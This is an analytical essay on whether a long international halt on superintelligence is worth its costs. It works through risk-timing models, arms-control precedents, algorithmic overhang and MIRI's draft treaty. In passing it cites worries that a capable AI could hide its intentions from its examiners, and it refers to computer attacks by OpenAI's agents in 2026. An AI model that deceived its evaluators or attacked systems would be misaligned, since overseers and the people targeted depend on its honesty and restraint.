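If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, *r* is about 0.051. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the transition risk reaches 0.001 / 0.052, or about 1.9%, which takes 46 years. With a background risk of 1% a year, it should launch when the transition risk reaches 16%, which takes just under 4 years. The table adds two other levels of background risk and the results of a thirty-year halt. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row.

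| Background risk | Launch when transition risk falls to | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome with the best wait | Chance after a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.2% | 90 years | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.9% | 46 years | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| 0.3% a year | 5.5% | 25 years | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| 1% a year | 16.3% | 4 years | 80.4% | 70.9% |

With these numbers, a thirty-year halt is better than an immediate launch as long as the background risk is below about 0.6% a year. That threshold is more than six times Ord's total for everything except AI. A risk of 1% a year, which would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century, is closer to the frequency of pandemics as bad as COVID-19 than to any of the extinction estimates above. So if safety work makes steady progress, background risk is a fairly weak objection to a long halt.

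Even people who think superintelligence is quite safe may have reason to favor a long wait. Suppose the transition risk is only 1% and the background risk is 0.01% a year, roughly in line with the superforecasters' low estimates. A wait of about 32 years then gives the highest chance of a good outcome, but raises it only from 99% to 99.5%. Anyone who gives much weight to the people who would die in those 32 years would think that gain too small to justify the wait.

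In Bostrom's formula, people launch when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are an individual's death rates before and after the launch. If *m*₁ were zero, this would be Binder's rule with individual death in place of extinction. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, people should accept a risk of about 32%, so in the worked example they should launch immediately. At the current world death rate of 0.76%, they should wait about ten years. Somebody who agrees with them about every fact but cares only about whether humanity survives should wait 46 years.

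Governments using the same arithmetic could be tempted to launch advanced AI too early. A government that fears nuclear attack may care mostly about its own survival, and its chance of being destroyed is higher than humanity's chance of extinction. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, then from its own point of view it should launch after 4 years, when the transition risk is still 16%. Binder notes that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, if it lowers the transition risk enough for such a government to launch but not enough for a launch to be in everyone's interest.

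The results also depend on whether safety progress slows over time. In the worked example, the transition risk falls by one percentage point in the first year and by less each year after that. If it instead fell by one point every year and reached zero after twenty years, the best wait would be twenty years whether the background risk was 0.1% or 1% a year, because each year of waiting would remove at least as much risk as it added. One critic of such straight-line models doubts that reducing the risk from 2% to 1% would be as easy as reducing it from 50% to 49%. That seems right if the last problems are the hardest, though a single discovery might remove most of the risk at once.

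A halt is much less useful if the transition risk falls slowly. If that risk falls by only 1% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, a thirty-year halt raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 83%. Waiting 79 years, the best length in this case, raises it only to 84%.

Because the background risk in this model never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually if nobody launches. Once waiting no longer makes a launch safer, even a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone is better than waiting forever. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the background risk never falls, but people might find other ways to make the world safe.

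### Would superintelligence remove these dangers?

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk completely. Dangers that would stay at the same level after the launch don't affect the best date, so *h* should include only the risk that superintelligence would remove. If superintelligence would remove only half of a 0.1% yearly risk, the best wait in the worked example rises from 46 to 59 years.

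Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help governments coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. The argument is more convincing for pandemics than for nuclear war, since a superintelligence could presumably detect a new virus early and design a vaccine quickly, although factories would still have to make it. Nuclear war depends more on what governments want. Advice would help only if they took it, and some wars begin because one side thinks it can gain something the other side would never agree to.

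An earlier analysis, *Differential technological development*, tried to compare these benefits with the dangers of AI. It used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and found that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme catastrophes, provided the world avoided the risks from AI itself. Most of the argument about a halt is over whether the world can avoid those risks.

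AI might also increase other dangers before it reduces them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain unilateral dominance through AI, and they hope the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking such dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attacks. Their argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but a country could plausibly feel threatened by a rival on the verge of superintelligence. If so, some of the risk of war comes from the race to build superintelligence. A halt that both sides trusted would reduce that risk, but one they didn't trust could cause conflicts over enforcement.

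AI has already sped up biological research considerably. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and AlphaFold has since predicted some 200 million. Ord doesn't think this directly affects existential risk, but he thinks faster progress in biology leaves less time to prepare for new dangers. He is also concerned that language models could help more people make and release dangerous pathogens. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will try.

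Direct evidence for that last worry is still limited. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, laboratory novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete a set of biology tasks than novices who had only the internet. But few people in either group completed the whole set, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models have improved since then, and the trial included only novices, so it didn't test how much AI would help people with scientific training.

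Evidence about computer attacks, such as the one by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, is more worrying. AI has clearly added to an existing danger before helping to remove it, though the evidence doesn't show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through hacking.

If AI raises other risks before it reduces them, the timing of a halt matters a great deal. A halt that began before AI was useful for making bioweapons would prevent that danger from growing. A later halt might leave the world particularly exposed, with models that help attackers but no superintelligence to defend against attacks. Suppose existing AI has raised the background risk from 0.1% to 0.2% a year. Over a thirty-year halt, the chance of extinction from background risks would then be 5.8% instead of 3%, and the best wait in the worked example would fall from 46 to 33 years. Some supporters of a pause think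 AI is likely to increase pandemic risk before reducing it, which is a good argument for an early halt but a weaker one for a late halt.

Scher and colleagues also consider controls on the use of existing models. These would avoid part of this problem, but they would be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can already download. If AI development continued instead, the next models might help attackers even more for a while. The alternative to a late halt is therefore a period of perhaps higher risk that ends sooner if the launch goes well.

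### Can faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that we are in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy us but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting ourselves. According to Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening this period, even if it made the near future more dangerous.

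Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the argument further in 2024. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is therefore the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent at that level, added up over all levels. If *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress, then

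total risk = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

Faster progress reduces total risk because humanity spends less time in each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 10% over fifty years but about 5% over twenty-five.

The model also implies that stopping all technological progress would keep the hazard rate constant, and any constant hazard eventually produces a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

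This alone doesn't show that more advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it well. So they add a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As in Jones's models, people are willing to spend more on safety as they get richer. The hazard rate rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as safety spending grows enough to outweigh their effect. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ, Jones's measure of how sharply extra consumption loses value, is above 1.

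In their worked example, the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same numbers, a pause in all technology that kept the risk at today's level for thirty years would add roughly a 3% risk of catastrophe, lowering the chance of avoiding one forever from 65% to 63%.

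Unlike a general pause, a halt on AI would let other technologies keep advancing. This could be worse for safety if biotechnology made pandemics easier to cause without AI to help prevent them. If the background risk started at 0.1% a year and rose by 2% of its value each year, it would add up to about 4% over thirty years, compared with 3% if it stayed constant. But vaccines and other protections would also improve during the halt.

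More importantly, the model's main result applies to risks that come from living with a technology, while the main danger of superintelligence is supposed to come from launching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider these transition risks. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, faster progress brings the same risks forward without changing their total. If rushing makes each technology more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Supporters of a halt seem to have this second case in mind, because they think developers need time to solve alignment.

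In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety methods improve with time at their own pace, however fast risky technology advances. The hazard rate is *A* × 1/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and the fraction shrinks as safety methods improve. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If technology accelerates so that *A* grows like 1 + *t* to the power of 1.5, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

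Whether alignment research resembles this example depends on how much it needs advanced AI. If researchers learn mainly by studying new systems, as Amodei and Bostrom suggest, a halt would slow safety research too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. The planner in their model makes the world safer by imposing stricter controls as people get richer. They also concede that faster growth may not reduce risk if real policies are bad enough. I expect their argument to be stronger against a halt that greatly slowed growth across the whole economy, since governments would then take longer to become rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

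### Reducing the danger without advanced AI

Governments can already do a lot to reduce background risk. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that the 2024 survey identified six policies that could together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, including a secure communications network for crises and thorough reviews of nuclear weapons safeguards. The survey found that a conflict between Russia and NATO or the United States was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, so the policies would depend on cooperation between governments that distrust each other.

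For pandemics, Ord is most hopeful about technologies that work against many pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Doctors could use it on a patient with a mysterious illness, and inspectors could use it on waste water, where a new virus might show up before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and filters would make it harder for diseases to spread indoors, and some kinds of ultraviolet light can kill germs in the air with little apparent harm to people. These measures need no great change in people's behaviour, and they would also prevent colds and flu.

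Vaccines have improved too. Ord notes that experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. This didn't require superintelligence, though millions of people still died before the vaccines were ready.

The estimated risk from climate change has also fallen since Ord wrote his book. The world's emissions are no longer heading for the worst scenarios, partly because governments and businesses have acted. Scientists have narrowed their likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so extreme warming now seems less likely. The change in emissions made the world safer, whereas the narrower range means that earlier estimates probably overstated the danger.

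Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen since his book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. Larger arsenals could make extinction more likely. Ord also notes that the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on reducing nuclear risks. It had provided about 45% of the money for that work.

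Ord also found the response to COVID disappointing. Countries cooperated for a few months before old political divisions returned, and Britain and the United States spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Researchers still make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though he thinks a laboratory escape may well have caused COVID. In his book he estimated that the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Governments could do much more, but a halt would not by itself make them do it.

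Even good defences would remove only part of the background risk in Ord's table. Halving the risk of nuclear war could save many lives but would barely change the chance of extinction, because Ord puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. Halving the risk from engineered pandemics would lower his total for dangers other than AI from about 9% to 7% a century, and the risk over a thirty-year halt from 2.7% to 2.2%. Most of the remaining risk would come from his unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers, and unforeseen dangers are hard to prepare for.

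## How a long halt could collapse or become permanent

Governments might abandon a planned thirty-year halt after ten years and race to launch, losing the other twenty years of safety work. They might also keep extending it until nobody seriously considers ending it, and the benefits of superintelligence would then never arrive. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could misfire. Some have little to do with the pause's length. For example, it might come too early to be useful and make people unwilling to try again. But the longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is to become permanent, and the more dangerous secret projects, accumulated computing power and entrenched controls become.

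### How a halt could break down

The simplest way for a halt to collapse is for a country to leave the treaty. MIRI's treaty lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties commonly include such a clause, and governments do use it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Like MIRI's treaty, it had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. That treaty lasted about three decades, but a halt on AI may be harder to sustain because it would require both countries to forgo a technology that might make them much richer, whereas the missiles offered neither any wealth.

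A country might also stay in the treaty and cheat. Suspicion alone could end the halt, because a government that thinks its rival has a secret project close to success has reason to start its own. Scher and colleagues write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

A long halt must also outlast the governments that agree to it. Thirty years would span seven or eight American presidential elections, and one president who thought the danger was exaggerated could give notice of withdrawal. A war between the United States and China would probably end inspections and give both sides a military reason to resume development. Bostrom worries that a pause might bring recession and pessimism, leading people to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Governments that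 saw it that way would be less likely to keep trusting each other.

A halt could collapse even if only a few countries defected. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but the two countries didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the existing frontier, and superintelligence might take considerably longer.

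### Two precedents from arms control

By early November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The halt relied on their promises, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

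The Soviet Union exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful in history, at roughly 50 megatons. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet government was almost certainly getting ready while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September 1961 and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962, the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any year before or since. Weapons designers had kept working throughout the moratorium, and they had nearly three years of ideas to try out.

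*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among temporary bans that later became law. A 1963 treaty did ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but only after the moratorium had collapsed, and it left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect. Governments could try again for a test ban because the bombs tested in 1961 and 1962 didn't destroy the world, but they might not get a second chance if an AI halt collapsed.

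The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can survive while a leading member ignores it. It came into force in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to write it, yet expanded its own programme in the 1970s and hid much of it in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

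The United States suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme, but Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

A secret AI project of today's kind would be easier to find than the Soviet bioweapons laboratories were, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. MIRI's treaty would also have inspectors. But research on better training methods might be as easy to hide as bioweapons research. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The Soviet programme also never had to make anything that worked perfectly. A covert superintelligence project would have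 to succeed only once, and 17 years might be enough time to do it.

### How much progress could pile up

Even if nobody cheats, an overhang can build up: computing power or know-how that accumulates during the halt and that developers could use all at once when it ends. Part of it is better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If training efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a fixed amount of computing power can train a model that would have needed *a*^*t* times as much at the start.

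If efficiency grows threefold a year, a fixed amount of computing power can do about 59,000 (3^10) times as much after ten years, compared with about 6 times as much if it grows 1.2-fold a year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for an unmonitored run at MIRI's limit of 10^22 operations to match what initially required a run at the legal maximum of 10^24.

| Yearly gain | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Unmonitored runs match the original maximum after |
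|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6 | 38 | 237 | 25 years |
| 1.5-fold | 58 | 3,300 | 192,000 | 11 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 59,000 | 3.5 billion | 206 trillion | 4 years |

The largest numbers are not believable as forecasts, because training can't get more efficient without limit. But it may still have a lot of room to improve, since today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same things.

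To keep legal models from becoming more capable, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor. After ten years of threefold annual gains, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, could perform in about five hours. With 1.2-fold annual gains, it would have to fall only to 1.6 × 10^23, which would take sixteen H100s about four months. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing the higher cap but almost no chance of enforcing the lower one.

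#### How fast algorithms improve

A common but very uncertain estimate is that algorithmic progress currently triples the effect of a given amount of computing power each year. Scher and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both take this figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' benchmark scores, release dates and training computation to reach a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. Sixfold annual gains for ten years would multiply the effect of fixed computing power by about 60 million.

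All these rates come from years in which companies were also using far more computing power each year, so they may overstate how quickly efficiency would improve under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer training methods at different scales. In very small runs of about 10^15 operations, all the innovations it tests together improve efficiency only about eightfold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. At the much larger scale of 2023, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 352-fold gain by itself.

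Some innovations help mainly when developers also scale up, which a fixed cap would prevent. This effect may be limited, however, because MIRI's cap of 10^24 is high enough for the transformer's advantage to be very large, and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from smaller experiments.

A ban on research should lower the rate much further. Most progress comes from paid researchers who run many experiments and share the results. A ban would take away their salaries, most of their computing power and their right to publish. Some progress would continue, because small experiments would stay legal and work on robots or drug discovery might produce ideas that also improve general-purpose AI. People may also find better ways to prompt old models, which MIRI's treaty doesn't count as training. Nobody has measured progress under such a ban, so the 1.2-fold rate is only an illustration of what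 a fairly successful ban might achieve.

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of normal progress. They worry that another such discovery would give inspectors little warning, whereas steady progress would at least show up in tests.

Barnett suggests that 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, based on the median of Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. MIRI sets its cap at the same level. Estimates of the brain's computation are very rough, so the match means little. But if Barnett is even approximately right, a cap at that level would not by itself prevent human-level AI, and the halt would depend on keeping people from discovering how to build it.

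#### Better and cheaper chips

Chips would add to the overhang if they kept improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would come to 14-fold over ten years and 2,600-fold over thirty. Barnett calculates that even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, normal progress might cancel the increase within a decade. To prevent this, MIRI's treaty would ban research on better AI chips and allow limits on how many factories produce. Ordinary phones and computers would keep improving, though, and Bostrom warns that in an extreme case a halt might last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

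### Why a sudden end could be worse than no halt

If a ten-year halt collapsed and companies immediately returned to the largest training runs they could afford before it, the jump in progress would depend on how fast algorithms had improved during the halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computation used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. That growth and threefold yearly gains in algorithms normally increase the effective scale of training about 15-fold a year. If algorithms had kept improving threefold a year during the halt, the first new models would represent about four years of normal progress all at once. If algorithms had improved only 1.2-fold a year, those models would represent about eight months of progress.

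Without a halt, the world would have had ten years of normal progress instead of four, so neither jump would bring it to where it would have been. An overhang therefore doesn't make superintelligence arrive earlier than it would have without a halt. The danger is that the last stage of progress toward superintelligence happens much faster.

With gradual progress, people can learn from systems that are dangerous enough to do damage but too weak to cause a catastrophe. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 were such a lesson. If companies skipped several generations of models, they would miss those lessons, and governments would have no time to adapt to the weaker systems first. A long research ban would also leave few people, including safety researchers, with recent experience training and studying large models.

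The race might also be worse the second time. If the halt ended because one country cheated or left, its rivals would assume that it had a head start and would have little reason to believe any new promise to slow down. A cautious company would probably have lost any lead it could have used to work on safety. Bostrom adds that a poorly enforced agreement leaves AI development to covert programmes and the least cooperative states, so the new leader might be one the treaty's founders would never have chosen.

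A rough calculation shows how much worse a hurried launch would have to be before a halt did more harm than good. Assume, as in an earlier example, that launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that safety work cuts this risk by 5% a year, to 4.3% after thirty years. Assume also that a collapse always leads to a hurried launch, and ignore background risk and the lives lost by waiting.

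| Chance of collapse each year | Chance that the halt lasts 30 years | The halt does harm if a hurried launch is riskier than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 65% |
| 2% | 55% | 39% |
| 5% | 21% | 24% |

If the chance of collapse is 1% a year, the halt makes sense even if a hurried launch would be three times as dangerous as launching now. At 5% a year, the halt will probably collapse, and it is a mistake if a hurried launch would be even slightly more dangerous than launching now. The calculation somewhat understates the case for a halt, because a collapse in year 25 would follow 25 years of safety work, some of which would still be useful. It also leaves out the benefits lost to the delay, which count against a halt.

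### MIRI's safeguards and their gaps

MIRI's treaty tries to prevent collapse by controlling chips, restricting research and threatening anyone who breaks the rules.

The chip controls are the strongest part. Within 120 days, every party would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities. Inspectors would check how the chips are used, and governments would update their registers every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

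Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a few hidden chips would matter little at first. They would matter more each year as algorithms improved, and the treaty's technical body would have to keep lowering the limits. Its director could tighten them immediately, but only for thirty days unless the council that runs the treaty approved.

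Verifying the research ban would rely on interviews, monitoring of where researchers work, auditors inside some organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics. Researchers could also make progress without doing anything visible, so the ban would probably slow new ideas but not stop them. The whistleblower rules might well bring violations to light sooner than in the case of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme that insiders kept secret for years.

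Enforcement of the treaty would begin with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. A country that withdrew would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips, and the other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These threats should deter most countries, but they are much less convincing against the United States or China, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that a halt should help to avoid. Under the treaty, parties should not retaliate against justified strikes, but a government under attack would be unlikely to accept that the strike was justified.

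The treaty's voting rules have a similar weakness. The United States and China would be the first members of the council, and every surprise inspection would need the consent of all its members. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own facilities. To compensate, the treaty lets both run their own intelligence operations, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the fate of the missile agreement suggests that suspicion without proof can end a treaty.

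Scher and colleagues also admit that leaving the chips in use shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country that broke the agreement would need to build superintelligence. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. The treaty keeps them so that people don't lose existing AI services. As a compromise, Scher and colleagues mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. That would make leaving the agreement less attractive, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use the switch during an unrelated dispute.

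### How a temporary halt could become permanent

In 2023, Barnett personally estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That estimate includes restrictions that would eventually end. He didn't consider a permanent halt particularly plausible, though he thought it worth worrying about.

Governments might ban AI indefinitely, as many have banned human cloning. They might also keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Or governments might make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990, has been described in roughly this way.

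The German example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the suspension returned the country to that plan after a brief change of course. Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists stopped some of these experiments in 1974 and replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines the following year. They could agree on how to contain the experiments, but nobody yet has comparable guidelines for superintelligence.

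Barnett thinks an AI halt would last mainly because it would be so hard to prove that a system is safe. If governments require that proof, and a clever system might hide its intentions from its examiners, he doubts that anyone could provide it for decades, or perhaps even centuries. The overhang gives governments another reason to hesitate, because the longer they wait, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities they can expect when the halt ends. Each year of the halt therefore makes ending it look more dangerous. People who never cared much about extinction might also defend the halt to protect their jobs, or because they had got used to it.

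But the rewards for restarting AI would be much greater than those for cloning people. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which persist because a small country can gain a lot by refusing to cooperate, and he expects AI to be far more tempting. His arguments suggest that a halt is more likely to collapse if the controls are weak and to become permanent if they are strong. Bostrom similarly argues that a loose ban pushes AI development into secret programmes, while a tightly enforced global ban leaves it nowhere to continue. Measures that prevent collapse can therefore also make the halt harder to end on purpose.

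#### Why each generation might wait again

Bostrom describes two ways people could postpone the launch of superintelligence forever without deciding to. The first is procrastination. Someone who has resolved to go swimming may hesitate at the edge of the cold water, then do the same the next day. Leaders who sincerely plan to launch in twenty years might likewise find, when the date arrives, that they would rather wait a little longer.

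A long halt could become permanent without anyone being inconsistent. Healthy people in early or middle adulthood have little to lose from waiting a few decades. By the time they are old enough to want advanced AI launched, a new group of healthy people with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them in power.

His timing formula shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier example of a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait was 9.4 years. Now suppose younger people replace aging leaders, so the people in charge always have a 0.1% chance of dying each year, about the rate for people in their thirties in a rich country. They would wait about 50 years, until the risk had fallen below 0.3%. Because they would still launch eventually, turnover alone would not make the halt permanent. That would also require something like procrastination or a constant hope that safety will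 improve a little further.

The people who decide on a halt may be old. The presidents of the United States and China are 80 and 73 in 2026, so both have a selfish reason to want superintelligence soon. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. MIRI's proposed council would be such a body. It would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to change it.

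### Controls that outlast their purpose

Barnett thinks that sustaining a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He reasons from the overhang that governments can monitor data centres while dangerous training needs a huge one, but would have to monitor everyone who owns a computer if training needs only a few. Stopping new algorithms would also mean policing what researchers write and say to each other. He adds that the world might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

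Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They write that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, and that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable. One of their arguments for banning research is that monitoring a few thousand researchers is better than monitoring billions of computers. They would also limit the danger through shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use those powers.

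Whether that works depends largely on how well the research ban holds. At 1.2-fold a year, governments could leave ordinary people's computers alone for a long time. At threefold, they would have to choose within a few years between much more intrusive monitoring and letting the halt fail.

Several readers of *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* disagreed with its author, Barnett, about the likely outcome. One argued that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the halt before they accepted totalitarian rule, so a halt would hardly make such rule more likely. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. The reader seems right about today's democracies, which would be unlikely to accept constant surveillance to prevent a distant danger. The argument is less reassuring if governments gain power gradually, because each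 new power adds only a little to the last and children who grow up with it think it normal.

The controls used to enforce a halt could also do harm after it ended. Barnett notes that East Germans remained more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians long after reunification, and suggests that the habits of a surveillance state might also persist. If so, superintelligence would arrive in a less free world, and whoever inherited the controls could use superintelligence to make them permanent.

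### Ending a halt on purpose

Supporters of a long halt don't generally want it to last forever. MIRI's staged plan ends with building superintelligence safely, and Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want it eventually, even though they call for a treaty of unlimited duration. Some supporters say never building it would itself be an existential catastrophe. These positions are good evidence of what the halt's founders intend, but the founders won't be in charge thirty years later, and much of the political support for a halt might come from people who oppose superintelligence altogether.

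An expiry date would give the intention some legal force. Under MIRI's draft, one country can block an end to the halt. If the treaty instead expired after twenty years unless every council member renewed it, any one of them could end the halt, which makes permanence less likely but collapse more likely. Everyone would also know when the race was due to restart, and would have a strong incentive to stockpile chips and train staff beforehand. The test moratorium began with a promise of only one year, and after that lapsed, it lasted only as long as both sides chose to hold back.

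A halt could end when agreed conditions are met instead of on a fixed date, which would reward progress on safety. One reader told Barnett that experts could approve particular kinds of AI once they were convinced each was safe, much as governments banned nuclear explosions but kept nuclear power. But the conditions are hard to write. MIRI's suggestions, such as years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts, leave a lot of room for argument, and governments might never meet a condition that required them to solve unemployment or the concentration of power first.

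The treaty could reduce these problems by naming the tests and judges before the halt begins, and by requiring the council to vote on resuming whenever a system passes. The judges would then have to give reasons for failing a system, which would make it harder to postpone the launch out of habit, though a government that had decided never to resume could still find a reason.

Governments could also lift the halt in steps. If they tripled the cap each year and held algorithms steady, the largest legal run would take about two years to grow from 10^24 operations to 10^25, and more than eight years to reach 10^28. Researchers could study each new generation of models before anyone trained the next, gaining much of the experience they would miss if the halt ended suddenly. However, inspectors would have to check the size of every large run instead of confirming that there were none, and any country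 that cheated would start from a much more capable model.

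## Whether extinction is a worse error than delay

Someone can accept that a long halt would be very costly and still support it, if they think that launching superintelligence too early would be a far worse mistake than launching it too late. The argument for that view has five steps:

1. If a halt turns out to be unnecessary, humanity loses some decades of benefits but can still enjoy all the later ones.
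2. If a launch causes extinction, humanity loses everything, including every later generation.
3. People can end a halt once they see that it was a mistake, but nobody can undo extinction.
4. A halt would make extinction less likely.
5. A long halt is therefore worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly.

The difference in size between the two mistakes would matter even if both were permanent. It also matters that a delay can be reversed, because people learn while they wait. If researchers discovered ten years into a halt that alignment was easy, governments could end it having lost ten years. A launch that caused extinction because alignment was hard would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

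### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

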